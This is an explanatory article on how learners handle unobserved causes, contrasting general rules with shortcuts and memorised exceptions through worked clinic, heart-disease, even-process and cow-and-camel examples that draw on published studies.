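# Learning general rules versus special cases when causes are unobserved

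## Hidden causes, general rules and special cases

Machine-learning models learn from records, which often leave out the causes of what they describe. A clinic may record each patient's temperature, cough and aches but not the infection behind them, because nobody tested for it. A model can still learn to predict one symptom from the others, either by working as if an illness linked the symptoms or by storing many separate regularities, each correct for some of the patients. Both ways may predict about equally well as long as new patients resemble the old ones. Their accuracy diverges when conditions change, such as when there is an outbreak, the model is used at a second hospital, or patients take a drug that lowers fevers.

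Several fields have worked on this problem using different terms. Philosophers write about common causes, psychologists about latent factors, and computer scientists about hidden variables, shortcuts and distribution shift. These terms overlap but are not interchangeable, and the clinic example is enough to distinguish them.

### One illness, three symptoms

Suppose the clinic records whether each patient has a fever, a cough and aches, and that one illness, which nobody records, makes all three more likely. The three symptoms are observed variables, and the illness is a hidden cause, meaning something in the world that produced the data but isn't recorded in them. Someone modelling the records can add a variable with the values "ill" and "not ill" and let it influence the symptoms. This is a latent variable, which is part of the model rather than the world. *Learning Belief Networks*, a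 section of an artificial-intelligence textbook, gives a practical test: a variable is latent if no column in the data records it for any example. Temperature isn't latent just because a nurse forgot to take one patient's, since other patients' temperatures are available to learn from. Adding a latent variable can even make a model smaller.

Suppose one patient in ten has an illness whose symptoms are fever and cough. An ill patient has each symptom with probability 0.8, and a patient without the illness has each with probability 0.1, for unrelated reasons. These figures come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020), which applies them to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's story about two actors who fall ill after sharing tainted food. The chance of a fever is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17, and the chance of a cough is the same. If the two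 symptoms were independent, they would occur together in 0.17 × 0.17 = 0.029 of patients. They actually occur together in 0.1 × 0.64 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.073 of patients, about two and a half times as often.

Fever and cough correlate here, though neither causes the other, because a patient with a fever is more likely to be ill, and ill patients tend to cough. The correlation vanishes within each group of patients, since 80% of ill patients and 10% of the others cough, whether or not they have a fever. Reichenbach said that the common cause "screens off" one effect from the other, meaning here that a doctor who already knows whether the patient is ill learns nothing more about the cough from the fever.

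Reichenbach turned this into a principle: if two events correlate and neither causes the other, they have a common cause that screens them off from each other. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, illustrate the possible explanations for a correlation with the old example of storks and human births, which correlate across Europe. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or economic development might affect both, and no amount of passive observation of the two numbers can distinguish these without further assumptions. The principle has disputed exceptions, the best known being entangled particles in quantum mechanics. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright imagined a factory whose process yields a useful chemical with probability 0.8 and releases a pollutant exactly when it yields the chemical, so the two stay correlated even among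 the occasions when the process ran. Clark Glymour objected that nobody has found such a factory. For patients and symptoms, the principle is a reasonable working assumption, though not a law of probability.

A doctor who does not know whether a patient is ill can estimate the probability from the symptoms. The fraction of all patients with both fever and cough is 0.073, and the fraction who have both symptoms and are ill is 0.08 × 0.8 = 0.064. A patient with both symptoms therefore has the illness with probability 0.064 / 0.073, or 88%. This is the posterior, the probability of a latent variable's values given what someone has observed. With a fever and no cough, it falls to 16%. Even a patient with both symptoms has a 12% chance of not being ill. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a correlation across many cases supports the belief that a common cause exists, but not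 that it was present in a particular case.

The posterior runs from effects to cause. A mechanism runs the other way. It is the way an effect depends on its direct causes, written either as a conditional probability or as an equation that computes the effect from its causes and some random noise. "An ill patient has a fever with probability 0.8, any other patient with probability 0.1" is a mechanism, and cough and aches have one each. The frequency of the illness counts as a fourth, with no causes listed. Multiplied together, they give the probability of any complete description of a patient:

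P(illness) × P(fever | illness) × P(cough | illness) × P(aches | illness)

The vertical bar means "given". One can also reproduce the recorded symptoms perfectly without the illness, by stating how common fever is, how likely a cough is with or without fever, and how likely aches are for each combination of fever and cough. The probabilities are the same, but the last two steps don't correspond to anything that happens in a patient's body.

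### When the conditions change

An environment is a set of data gathered under one set of conditions. The clinic in an ordinary month is one environment, and the clinic during an outbreak, when half the patients have the illness, is another. The probability of disease given the symptoms is much higher during the outbreak, but the disease produces the same symptoms as before. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) uses a similar outbreak to make this point.

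| Recorded symptoms | Ill, ordinary month | Aches, ordinary month | Ill, outbreak | Aches, outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever and cough | 88% | 71% | 98% | 79% |
| Only one of them | 16% | 22% | 64% | 55% |
| Neither | 0.5% | 10% | 5% | 13% |

Every figure in the table changes, and the chance of aches in a patient with only one other symptom more than doubles, even though the mechanisms for fever, cough and aches are the same in both months. A learner that stored the ordinary-month aches column as a list now has every entry wrong, while one that represents the illness is wrong only about the one-in-ten rate of illness.

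Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, give the general condition. The probability of a target variable given all of its direct causes stays the same in every environment, provided that nothing interferes with the target itself. They add that this can fail if the list of causes is incomplete. In the clinic, the only direct cause of aches is the illness, which has no column in the table. So the guarantee does not cover a prediction of aches from fever and cough, and the table shows such a prediction going wrong. The paper's method mostly concerns the easier case where no hidden variable influences the target.

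An outbreak changes how common the illness is, while a new strain that rarely causes fever would change a mechanism. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) makes the same distinction between two ways hospitals can differ. In "label shift", the number of patients with a disease differs, and in "conditional shift", the disease or the scanner makes the images look different. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends assuming label shift for diagnosis because diseases cause symptoms. That assumption holds for the outbreak but not for the new strain. Standard corrections for label shift also start from a classifier trained on patients with known diagnoses, which the clinic in the example does not have.

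An intervention is a deliberate change from outside that sets a variable, or alters its mechanism, and leaves the other mechanisms alone. As Schölkopf and colleagues put it, "closing umbrellas does not stop the rain", although open umbrellas are excellent evidence of rain. Suppose the clinic gives every patient a drug that abolishes fever and does nothing else. Before the drug, 17% of all patients had a cough, but only 12% of those without a fever did. Now nobody has a fever, and 17% still have a cough. A model that treats "no fever" as evidence against illness will be wrong, because the drug removes fever whether or not a patient is ill. This is a hard intervention, which fixes the variable's value. A weaker drug that cut the chance of fever in ill patients from 0.8 to 0.4 would be a soft one.

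Predictions are much easier for ordinary new patients. If they come from the same clinic under the same conditions, their records follow the same distribution, meaning that every combination of values has the same probability as before. Researchers call such data i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed", and statistical learning theory guarantees that suitable algorithms approach the lowest achievable error on them as the training data grow. The guarantee does not cover the outbreak, because the outbreak changes the distribution. Correct prediction on data from a different distribution is called out-of-distribution generalisation, and more data from ordinary months is not enough to achieve it.

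### What the learner may have stored

Suppose the task is to predict aches, and the records also contain a clinic code and a patient number. A general rule is a learned relation that stays correct across conditions because it matches a mechanism. For example, ill patients have aches with probability 0.8, and others with probability 0.1. A special case is correct only for one region, context or example of the data. For instance, "22% of patients with a fever and no cough have aches" is true in ordinary months but badly wrong in the outbreak.

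Now suppose the records come from two clinics, one of them in a district where the illness is common. The clinic code then predicts aches but doesn't cause them. This is a shortcut, a surface correlation that predicts the answer in the training data and fails when conditions change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a very similar real case. A classifier detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly poorly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

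*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) defines a shortcut more narrowly, as a rule that agrees with the intended rule on every training input and has a shorter description. Geirhos and colleagues require only that the rule pass tests on i.i.d. data and fail on other data, so their definition also covers shortcuts that are no shorter to describe than the intended rule. The narrower definition makes clear why shortcuts are so hard to avoid. A preference for simple rules usually helps, but it can favour the shortcut over the intended rule.

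Memorisation is fitting a training example through features peculiar to that example. Patient 4417 had aches with neither fever nor cough, and a model can get this record right by associating aches with the number 4417. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures memorisation as the number of bits the trained model saves in describing a record, beyond what knowledge of the true data-generating process already saves. Under the true process, this patient had a 10% chance of aches, so recording that the aches occurred takes about 3.3 bits. A model that has stored the patient's record saves nearly all of those bits. Correct output alone does not prove memorisation, since a language model that gives the right value of 2 to the power of 100 may have calculated it.

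Ordinary testing catches memorisation, because the number 4417 doesn't help with the next patient, but it misses the shortcut, because the clinic codes still work for new patients at the same two clinics. Geirhos and colleagues built a toy version of this problem with pictures of stars and moons. In both the training pictures and the i.i.d. test pictures, the object could be identified by its shape, number of white pixels or position. A simple network scored well on the test but had learned position, which became clear only when it was tested on pictures with the objects moved elsewhere.

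None of this gives a sharp boundary between rules and special cases. A relation is more general the more conditions it holds under. The link between patient 4417 and aches does not hold for any new patient. The clinic code works for new patients but not at a third clinic. The 22% figure holds in any clinic where one patient in ten is ill, and the relation between illness and aches also holds through the outbreak. A new strain could break that relation too, and then only some deeper relation, about how infection produces inflammation, would still hold. Schölkopf and colleagues quote an old question from economics about such relations: "How autonomous is it?" Their own example is the dependence of temperature on altitude, which they expect to be the same or nearly the same at Austrian and Swiss weather stations even though the altitudes differ.

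### A latent variable need not be a cause

So far, the latent variable in the model has matched the patients' illness, but fitting a model does not ensure this. Cooper (1995), in *A Bayesian Method for Learning Belief Networks that Contain Hidden Variables*, describes a hidden variable as a "postulated entity", so a model can include one that does not match any real cause.

Symptoms may correlate because they cause one another, without sharing a common cause. For example, coughing may keep patients awake, lack of sleep may make them ache, and aching may keep them awake still longer. *Network Psychometrics* (2016) shows that latent variables can describe such a network, one for each group of items that all connect to one another, even when the items have no common cause. The difference matters for treatment because a syrup that only suppresses the cough would reduce the aches in this network,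 but would not affect them if one illness caused both.

Alternatively, the illness may exist, but the model may be wrong about what it causes. Suppose patients with more symptoms stay longer in hospital. The illness might prolong the stay, or the ward might send people home once their temperature is normal, in which case the fever itself determines how long they stay. *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation* (2020) makes this point about questionnaires that measure a psychological trait. The usual model, in which one latent variable produces all the answers, is compatible with the trait, the individual answers, or both affecting a later outcome.

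The match can also be rough. If the illness comes in mild, moderate and severe forms, a latent variable with only the values "ill" and "not ill" will generally leave some correlation between fever and cough among the ill, since the severe cases have more of both. Perfect screening off also doesn't prove that a variable is a cause, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* warns against confusing the two. An antibody present in all the ill patients and no others would screen off the symptoms as well as the illness does, but removing it might cure nobody. A further problem, called identifiability, is whether the data single out one latent variable at all.

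### Being able to represent the cause, and learning to

Even when a single illness is real, a learner may fail to use it for one of two reasons. Its design may make it unable to represent the illness, so that no setting of its parameters would compute the posterior. Or a suitable setting may exist, but training may not find it. Proof that a network is large enough to represent the illness is therefore not evidence that a trained network does so, and a trained network that fails in an outbreak may still have been able to represent the illness.

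A learner's design can rule out some solutions. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors at every position in an image, could not have used the shortcut of telling stars from moons by their position. When the design allows several solutions that fit the data, the result depends on the learner's inductive bias, meaning the kind of function it tends to learn.

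In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) trained a simple linear classifier on examples with one reliable feature and one misleading feature that agreed with the right answer 90% of the time. The classifier relied on the misleading feature at first, then switched to the reliable one. When they added random features unique to each example, without changing the classifier's design, it memorised the exceptions and kept relying on the misleading feature. The classifier could represent the correct rule in both cases. But the reliable feature was present in the input, whereas the clinic's illness has to be inferred from its symptoms before any rule can use it.

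## What it costs to leave the hidden cause out of a model

A model of the clinic's three symptoms needs seven numbers whether or not it includes the illness. A model that includes the illness uses one number for how common it is and six for how likely each symptom is among patients who have it and patients who don't. A model that leaves it out uses one for fever, two for cough (with and without fever) and four for aches (one for each combination of fever and cough). Statisticians call these numbers parameters and count only the free ones, so they leave out the chance of not having a fever, which follows from the chance of having one.

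With only two symptoms, adding the illness would make the model larger, at five parameters against three. But each further symptom adds just two parameters to the model with the illness, while in the model without it each new symptom needs a table twice as long as the last one. For n symptoms, the totals are:

With the illness: 1 + 2n

Without it: 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−1) = 2^n − 1

*The Bayesian Network Representation*, a chapter of a textbook on probabilistic models, gives the same two formulas for any set of yes-or-no features that depend on one yes-or-no class.

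| Symptoms | Parameters with the illness | Parameters without it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 5 | 11 | 31 |
| 10 | 21 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 41 | 1,048,575 |

We can't simply drop rows from the larger model, because when the model has no variable for the illness, each symptom is evidence about whether the patient is ill and so changes the probability of all the others.

### One rule spread over 512 rows

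Suppose the clinic records ten symptoms, and each behaves like fever, with a probability of 0.8 in ill patients and 0.1 in others. In the model without the illness, the last table needs 512 rows to give the chance of the tenth symptom for every combination of the other nine. Since the symptoms all have the same probabilities, only the number present matters, so the 512 rows contain ten different values. A patient with exactly four of the nine symptoms has a 24% chance of the tenth, and that figure appears in 126 rows. With exactly five, the chance is 73%, which appears in another 126 rows.

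All of these rows follow from one general rule, the pair of probabilities 0.8 and 0.1, and differ only in how likely the patient is to be ill. A learner that fills in the table row by row doesn't use this rule, so it has to learn each of the 126 identical entries from only the patients with exactly that combination of symptoms.

There are very few such patients. In 10,000 records, about 3,500 people have none of the nine symptoms and all fall into one row. Of the 512 rows, 252 are for combinations of four or five symptoms, and each of these gets less than one patient on average. The model that includes the illness can estimate its figure of 0.8 from the roughly 1,000 ill patients, although it must first infer who they probably are.

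In the outbreak, only one of the smaller model's 21 parameters is wrong, against all 1,023 of the larger model's.

### The heart-disease network

Including a disease's causes as well as its symptoms makes the tables longer still. The usual example comes from *Learning Probabilistic Models*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence. Three risk factors (smoking, diet and exercise) influence heart disease, which influences three symptoms. Each of the seven variables has three values, such as none, moderate and severe. The data record the risk factors and symptoms but not the disease. The chapter points out that a recorded diagnosis wouldn't substitute for observing the disease, because a doctor's diagnosis is a consequence of the symptoms.

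A probability distribution over three values has two free parameters, because the three probabilities must sum to 1. Each variable therefore needs two parameters for every combination of values of the variables it depends on.

| Variable | With heart disease | Without heart disease |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking, diet, exercise | 3 × 2 = 6 | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| Heart disease | 27 × 2 = 54 | not in the model |
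| First symptom | 3 × 2 = 6 | 27 × 2 = 54 |
| Second symptom | 3 × 2 = 6 | 81 × 2 = 162 |
| Third symptom | 3 × 2 = 6 | 243 × 2 = 486 |
| Total | 78 | 708 |

Heart disease takes 54 parameters, two for each of the 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations of the three risk factors. Each symptom depends directly only on the disease, so its table needs just three rows. If the model leaves out the disease, the first symptom depends directly on the risk factors and needs 27 rows. The second depends on the risk factors and the first symptom, so it needs 81 rows. The third depends on the risk factors and both earlier symptoms, so it needs 243.

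A model with no structure, listing the probability of every combination of the six recorded variables, would need 3^6 − 1 = 728 parameters. The network without the hidden variable needs only 20 fewer, because the three risk factors are independent, so removing that one variable has lost nearly all the structure. *Learning Belief Networks in the Presence of Missing Values and Hidden Variables* describes this network as the simplest one without the hidden variable that can capture the same distribution.

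The example goes back to *Adaptive Probabilistic Networks with Hidden Variables* (Binder, Koller and colleagues, 1997), where the hidden variable had only two values. That version needs 45 parameters, while the model without the hidden variable still needs 708, since the recorded variables haven't changed. A model with a k-valued disease variable needs 33k − 21 parameters. With 23 values it needs 738, more than the model without the variable. The reduction can also be small. In *Learning Belief Networks*, including a hidden variable with two causes and two effects, all yes-or-no, reduces the count only from 14 to 10.

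This simplification depends on the assumption that symptoms are unrelated among patients with the same level of disease. *The Bayesian Network Representation* describes what went wrong when early diagnostic systems assumed this about all their evidence. High blood pressure and obesity both indicate heart disease, but they also tend to occur together for other reasons, so a model that treated them as independent evidence counted the same evidence twice. In some studies, diagnoses got worse as the model used more features.

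### What the extra parameters cost in data

Friedman compares models of different sizes using a score that subtracts (log N)/2 for each parameter, where N is the number of records. With 1,000 records and base-2 logarithms, the penalty is about five bits per parameter. Leaving the disease out of the heart-disease model adds 630 parameters, so the larger model would have to describe the records in about 3,100 fewer bits to earn the same score. If the model with the disease is correct, the larger one can fit the records better only by fitting noise.

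Binder and colleagues measured how much more data a model needs when it leaves out the hidden variables. They used an invented model of car insurance with 27 variables, such as the driver's age and the ruggedness of the car, only 15 of which appear in the data. The task was to predict three of those 15 from the other 12. A model with the correct structure, including the hidden variables, reached an average error of about 2.0 after some 500 cases. (The error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true outcome, so lower is better.) A model that linked the recorded variables directly, using tables, needed about 200,000 cases to do as well.

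Binder and colleagues also tried small neural networks with no declared latent variables. These quickly reached an error of about 2.2 and then improved very slowly, as did decision trees and nearest-neighbour methods. The researchers concluded that all three methods had learned the most obvious regularities, chiefly that most people never make a claim, but not the more complex patterns.

The 400-fold difference is good evidence about tables, but the neural-network result is harder to interpret. Binder and colleagues concede that the comparison was not "fair", because they gave the winning model the true structure in advance. Their neural networks also had at most ten units in their hidden layers and predicted the three outputs separately, so they could not have represented correlations among the outputs with any amount of data. A network that predicted the outputs one at a time, each given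 the ones before, could represent those correlations.

### When no table is long enough

A large enough table is correct in the heart-disease example, but for sequences even a large table can be wrong. The standard example is the even process, which generates strings of 0s and 1s in which the 1s always come in blocks of even length, such as 0110011110. It has two hidden states, A and B. In state A, the process either emits a 0 and stays in A or emits a 1 and moves to B, with equal probability. In state B, it always emits a 1 and returns to A. As *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014) explains, A means that the current block of 1s has an even length so far, and B means that it has an odd length.

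Counting the 1s since the last 0 gives the state. Suppose a model instead stores a table of what tends to follow each combination of the last k symbols. If those symbols include a 0, the row is exact, because the 1s since the last 0 can be counted. If they are all 1s, the row covers both even and odd blocks. For k = 10, this happens at one position in 32. The best entry for that row is a one-in-three chance that a 0 comes next, although the true chance is always either one half or zero.

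Extending the window to twelve symbols increases the table from 1,024 rows to 4,096 and halves the frequency of the bad row, but no window, however long, eliminates it. *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* reports that the avoidable uncertainty about the next symbol shrinks at a matching rate, by about half for every two symbols added to the window.

The problem arises because recent symbols may not reveal which state the process is in, not because it has two states. *Inferring Markov Chains* compares the even process with another that has the same two states and the same moves between them, but with the symbols attached differently so that a 0 never follows a 0. In that process the last symbol always identifies the state, so a table over one past symbol is exact. For the even process, the window had to be at least ten symbols long to come close to the true level of randomness, and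 the estimate needed about 20 times as much data. A statistical comparison of window lengths did favour even lengths over odd ones, which hinted at the process's underlying structure.

A table that is never exact may still be good enough. In *Prediction with a Short Memory*, Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016) prove that for any process with n hidden states, a table over the last (log n)/ε symbols comes within an average error of ε of the best possible predictor. This holds however far back the dependencies reach. They explain that a badly predicted symbol must carry a lot of information about the past, and once that symbol is in the window, it improves later predictions. Bad predictions can't go on for long because there is a limited amount to learn about the past.

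The table may still be enormous. With 16 hidden states, ten possible symbols and a permitted error of half a bit, the window is eight symbols long and the table has 100 million rows, while the hidden-state model has only about 400 parameters. In principle, a learner needs only enough data to fit those parameters. But Sharan and colleagues also show that, under a standard kind of assumption about which computations are hard, no efficient algorithm can predict some families of these processes well from much less data than the table requires. So a learner may be unable to find a compact model in reasonable time even when one exists.

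Average error also doesn't show where the mistakes are. Sharan and colleagues suggest that it may be the wrong measure for tasks such as language, where a few long-range dependencies matter a great deal. A change in conditions can also make a rare mistake common. If the coin in the even process became biased, so that state A produced a 1 nine times in ten, a run of ten 1s would fill the window at 59% of positions, up from 3%. The table would then use its incorrect row more than any other. In a model with the hidden state, only one number would have to change, the bias of the coin.

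### Predicting without a declared latent variable

All of these problems come from storing a dependence as a table. A formula can be much shorter. Binder and colleagues give the example of noisy-OR, which applies when several causes can each produce an effect independently. Suppose a cold alone causes fever with probability 0.4, flu with probability 0.8 and malaria with probability 0.9. A patient with both a cold and flu avoids fever only if neither causes it, which happens with probability 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. Three numbers replace a table of eight rows. In a large medical network called CPCS, formulas of this sort reduce the number of parameters from 133,931,430 to 8,254.

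A formula can also replace the clinic's 512 rows. Each symptom a patient has multiplies the odds of illness by 0.8/0.1, or 8, and each symptom the patient lacks multiplies them by 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. *The Bayesian Network Representation* gives the general version, in which the odds are a product with one factor per symptom. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. For nine symptoms, the sum starts at −15.7 and rises by 3.58 for each symptom present. The logistic function converts these log-odds into the posterior probability of illness. Multiplying that probability by 0.7 and adding 0.1 gives the chance of the tenth symptom.

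A single hidden unit in an ordinary neural network, followed by a simple output layer, computes this with twelve parameters: nine weights, a constant, and two more for the output. These parameters reproduce all 512 rows exactly, although nobody has declared a latent variable or specified that there is an illness.

The same reasoning applies to any hidden cause. If z is the hidden cause, then:

p(next | past) = Σ_z p(next | z, past) p(z | past)

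The right-hand side is a sum over the possible values of z, written Σ_z. Each term is the prediction of what comes next if that value is correct, multiplied by the value's posterior probability given the past. For a patient with fever and a cough, the chance of aches is 0.877 × 0.8 + 0.123 × 0.1 = 0.71, as in the clinic's ordinary-month table. The left-hand side is a function of the recorded past and doesn't contain z, so a learner flexible enough to fit that function can predict as well as a model that has the latent variable, possibly by computing the posterior along the way.

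The posterior for the even process takes very little computing, because a network that reads one symbol at a time needs to store only one bit, which it flips at every 1 and resets at every 0. Other processes need more memory. *Inferring Markov Chains* describes one with two states, A and B. State A always emits a 1, then either stays or moves to B with equal probability. State B either emits a 1 and stays, or emits a 0 and moves to A, also with equal probability. After a 0, the state is A. The probability of B is then 1/2 after one further 1, 2/3 after two, 3/4 after three, and so on, without ever repeating. Exact prediction would take infinitely many internal states, or one number that the learner keeps updating. Yet short tables estimated the randomness of this process quite well, because the successive probabilities soon become nearly equal.

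The formula is an identity, however, and holds for a 512-row lookup table as well as for the twelve-parameter network, so either could predict familiar data accurately. A network that computes the posterior can also still be wrong during an outbreak. The constant −15.7 includes the logarithm of the usual odds of illness, one to nine. When half the patients are ill, that constant should rise by 2.2 and everything else should stay the same. Somebody who knows this can correct the one-unit network by changing the constant, but in a larger network the rate of illness may be spread over thousands of weights.

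A neural network does not need to store special cases just because the data has no column for the latent variable. It takes experiments to find out whether training finds the few weights that can serve in place of that variable or stores the rows one by one.

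## How training produces a shortcut plus memorised exceptions

Suppose a classifier has to tell cows from camels in 1,000 photographs. In 900 of them, the animal has its usual background, which is grass for cows and sand for camels, and in the other 100 the backgrounds are swapped. The animal and the background are correlated because both depend on where the photograph was taken. The dataset doesn't record the location, so it is a hidden cause.

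The background alone gives the right answer for 900 training photographs. A flexible classifier can get the remaining 100 right by memorising them, using details such as a fence post that appears in no other photograph. It then reaches 100% training accuracy, just as a classifier would if it had learned the general rule and went by the animal's shape. The memorised details don't appear in new photographs, so the memorising classifier has only the background to go on. It scores about 90% on new photographs from the same places, but about 10% if the usual background appears in only 10% of the test photographs.

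### Following the gradient

Gradient descent changes a model's weights in small steps, each in the direction that most quickly reduces the loss on the training data. For a linear classifier, these steps can be worked out by hand. The classifier scores an image by taking a weighted sum of its features, with a positive score favouring the correct animal, and converts the score into a probability. An image's error is one minus the probability of the correct animal. At each step, every image changes the weight on each feature in proportion to the image's error and the size of the feature.

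Suppose the shape has a size of 1 and the background a size of 5, the value Bayat and colleagues used to make their misleading feature easier to learn. Each photograph also has thousands of small details of its own, whose squared sizes add up to 1,000 in this illustration.

At the start, every weight is zero and every error is 0.5. All 1,000 images increase the weight on the shape, by a total of 500. For the background, 900 images increase the weight and 100 decrease it, for a net increase of 800 × 0.5 × 5 = 2,000. Each unit of background weight also moves the score five times as far, so the background's effect on the scores grows 20 times as fast as the shape's.

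Soon the background adds about 2.2 to the score of each usual photograph and subtracts 2.2 from the score of each exception. The errors are then 0.1 for each of the 900 usual photographs and 0.9 for each of the 100 exceptions. Each group's errors total 90, so their effects on the background weight cancel and the weight stops growing. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) derives the same balance point for an idealised neuron. The shape weight grows by only 180 per step instead of 500, because the errors on most images are already small.

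The exceptions still have large errors, which the classifier can remove by using each exception's own details. In one step, these details improve an exception's score by 0.9 × 1,000 = 900, while the shape improves it by 180. Once the classifier has memorised the exceptions, their errors no longer limit the background weight, which starts to grow again.

Longer training doesn't undo this. A classifier of this kind gradually approaches the maximum-margin solution, which uses the smallest weights that give every training image a score of at least 1. If the details of different photographs don't overlap, that solution produces the following scores, apart from rounding:

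| Photograph | Shape | Background | Own details | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual, in the training data | +0.28 | +0.56 | +0.17 | +1 |
| Exception, in the training data | +0.28 | −0.56 | +1.28 | +1 |
| Exception, new | +0.28 | −0.56 | about 0 | −0.28 |

The classifier has learned something about shape, but not enough to outweigh the background in a new exception. If the photographs had no unique details, the same calculation would give the shape a contribution of 1 and the background 0.

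Two older explanations help to explain why the classifier learns the background first. "Simplicity bias", which researchers were discussing by 2020, is the tendency of neural networks to rely on whichever feature is simplest to learn, even when a more complex one predicts better. "Gradient starvation", a term from a 2021 paper by Pezeshki and others, occurs when a feature learned early shrinks the errors, as in the drop from 500 to 180, and so leaves less gradient for the other features. Bayat and colleagues add that the classifier may never learn the shape as well as it learns the background, because memorisation removes the remaining errors.

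### Is memorisation to blame?

Bayat and colleagues prove a general version of this result for linear classifiers. In their set-up, the background matches the animal in more than 50.1% of the training images but only half of the test images. As the training set grows and the penalty on large weights shrinks, the classifier fits every training image. It also classifies new images correctly if the images have no unique details, but otherwise it classifies them by background alone. This second result requires the number of unique details to keep growing as images are added, and the background to be strong enough that the classifier learns it faster than the details.

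The first of those requirements matters in practice. In the cow-and-camel example, the size of the details is fixed. Training on 10,000 photographs in the same proportions would reverse the outcome, with the shape contributing 0.78 to the score and the background 0.17. This is because every photograph strengthens the weight on the shape, whereas a particular fence post helps with only one.

Larger networks show the same pattern. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) uses the term "spurious memorization" for a network's ability to predict exceptions correctly during training by memorising them in some part of the model. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), networks trained in the ordinary way in several cases classified less than 10% of unseen examples from their worst group correctly.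 The worst group is the combination of label and shortcut on which a model is least accurate, such as camels on grass. Accuracy fell most when the shortcut was very simple, such as the opacity of a watermark.

Bayat and colleagues conclude that a shortcut does harm when combined with memorisation. LaBonte and Muthukumar's result complicates this, because their network is trained on fresh random examples at every step and has no fixed exceptions to memorise. The inputs are strings of bits. The right answer depends on whether the first two bits differ, and the third bit usually matches that answer. They prove that if exceptions, where the third bit doesn't match, are rare enough, the network follows the third bit and gets nearly all the exceptions wrong, even with enough data to learn the rule if there were no shortcut. As the weight on the third bit grows, the errors on ordinary examples become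 tiny, and the gradient for the rule shrinks exponentially.

Their theorem covers only the extreme case in which the share of exceptions falls towards zero as the strings get longer. In their simulations, the network learned the rule when exceptions were common enough, though some of its units kept following the third bit. LaBonte and Muthukumar also give an approximate formula for how long the rule takes to overtake the shortcut in a single neuron. With a starting weight of 0.01, it takes about 13 units of training time if 10% of examples are exceptions, 59 if 1% are, and 400 if 0.1% are. So a network can end up with a shortcut either because memorisation removes the errors that would have led it to the rule, or because exceptions are so rare that training ends before it learns the rule.

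### Correcting for memorisation during training

If a model has memorised an image, it predicts that image well only when the image was in its training data. Bayat and colleagues measured memorisation by estimating how much the probability of the right answer for an image would fall if that image were removed from training. They used Waterbirds, a standard benchmark with 4,795 training images of birds on land or water backgrounds. Under ordinary training, the drop was larger for birds on a background unusual for their type, which suggests that the network had memorised more of them.

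Memorisation-aware training is a remedy that uses predictions for images a network hasn't seen. It first trains two networks on random halves of the data and uses each to predict the labels of the other half. For a cow on sand, the prediction will usually be "camel". It converts these predictions into calibrated probabilities by counting how often each kind of prediction is right. Then it trains the main network with the logarithm of those probabilities added to its scores.

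In the cow-and-camel example, predictions based on the background are right 90% of the time, so the added term puts the right animal's score about 2.2 ahead of the other's for each usual photograph and 2.2 behind for each exception. This is the balance point described earlier. The background weight starts at zero and training does not tend to increase it, while the shape weight still grows. The network can still memorise exceptions, but even a small weight on the shape is now enough to classify new images correctly. Bayat and colleagues also stop training when accuracy on the worst-performing group of a separate validation set stops improving.

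They compared worst-group accuracy on four datasets, two of images and two of text, without giving any method the group labels:

| Dataset | Shortcut | Ordinary training | XRM with GroupDRO | Memorisation-aware training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | background | 66.4% | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| CelebA (blond hair) | gender | 54.3% | 89.1% | 89.9% |
| MultiNLI (contradiction) | negation words | 67.9% | 72.1% | 73.0% |
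| CivilComments (toxicity) | not specified | 67.2% | 72.2% | 68.1% |

The improvement over ordinary training is large for images and much smaller for text. Average accuracy can also fall, as it did on CelebA, from 95.4% to 92.3%. The middle column shows results for a rival method that estimates which group each example belongs to and minimises the loss on the worst group. It does about as well on three datasets and better on the fourth, without targeting memorisation directly. The results therefore show that held-out mistakes are a useful signal, but they don't establish that memorisation was the main cause of the original failures.

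Removing memorised examples from a finished network is difficult because they may not be in one place. Early studies found them mainly in the later layers, but as *FairDropout* (2025) notes, more recent work found them at any depth. Memorised relations may also be harder to pass on to another network. In *Learning from Teaching Regularization*, Jin, Che and colleagues (2024) trained one image classifier on the full CIFAR-100 training set and another, which overfitted, on only 2,560 of its images. They then trained identical "student" networks to imitate each. The overfitted classifier's student learned more slowly and matched its teacher less closely. However, the experiment tested overfitting to a small sample, not whether a shortcut such as relying on the background would be hard to imitate.

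### When memorising is necessary

Vitaly Feldman argued in 2020 that accurate prediction can require memorisation. Real data often contain many rare subgroups, and a training set may have only one example of each. Suppose that 20% of animal photographs show one of 200 rare breeds, all equally common. In 1,000 photographs, about 74 of the breeds will appear exactly once, and those breeds will make up about 7.4% of new photographs. If no general rule covers a breed, the learner must rely on that one example. It also can't tell whether a strange example is a rare breed or a labelling mistake, so it may have to memorise both kinds.

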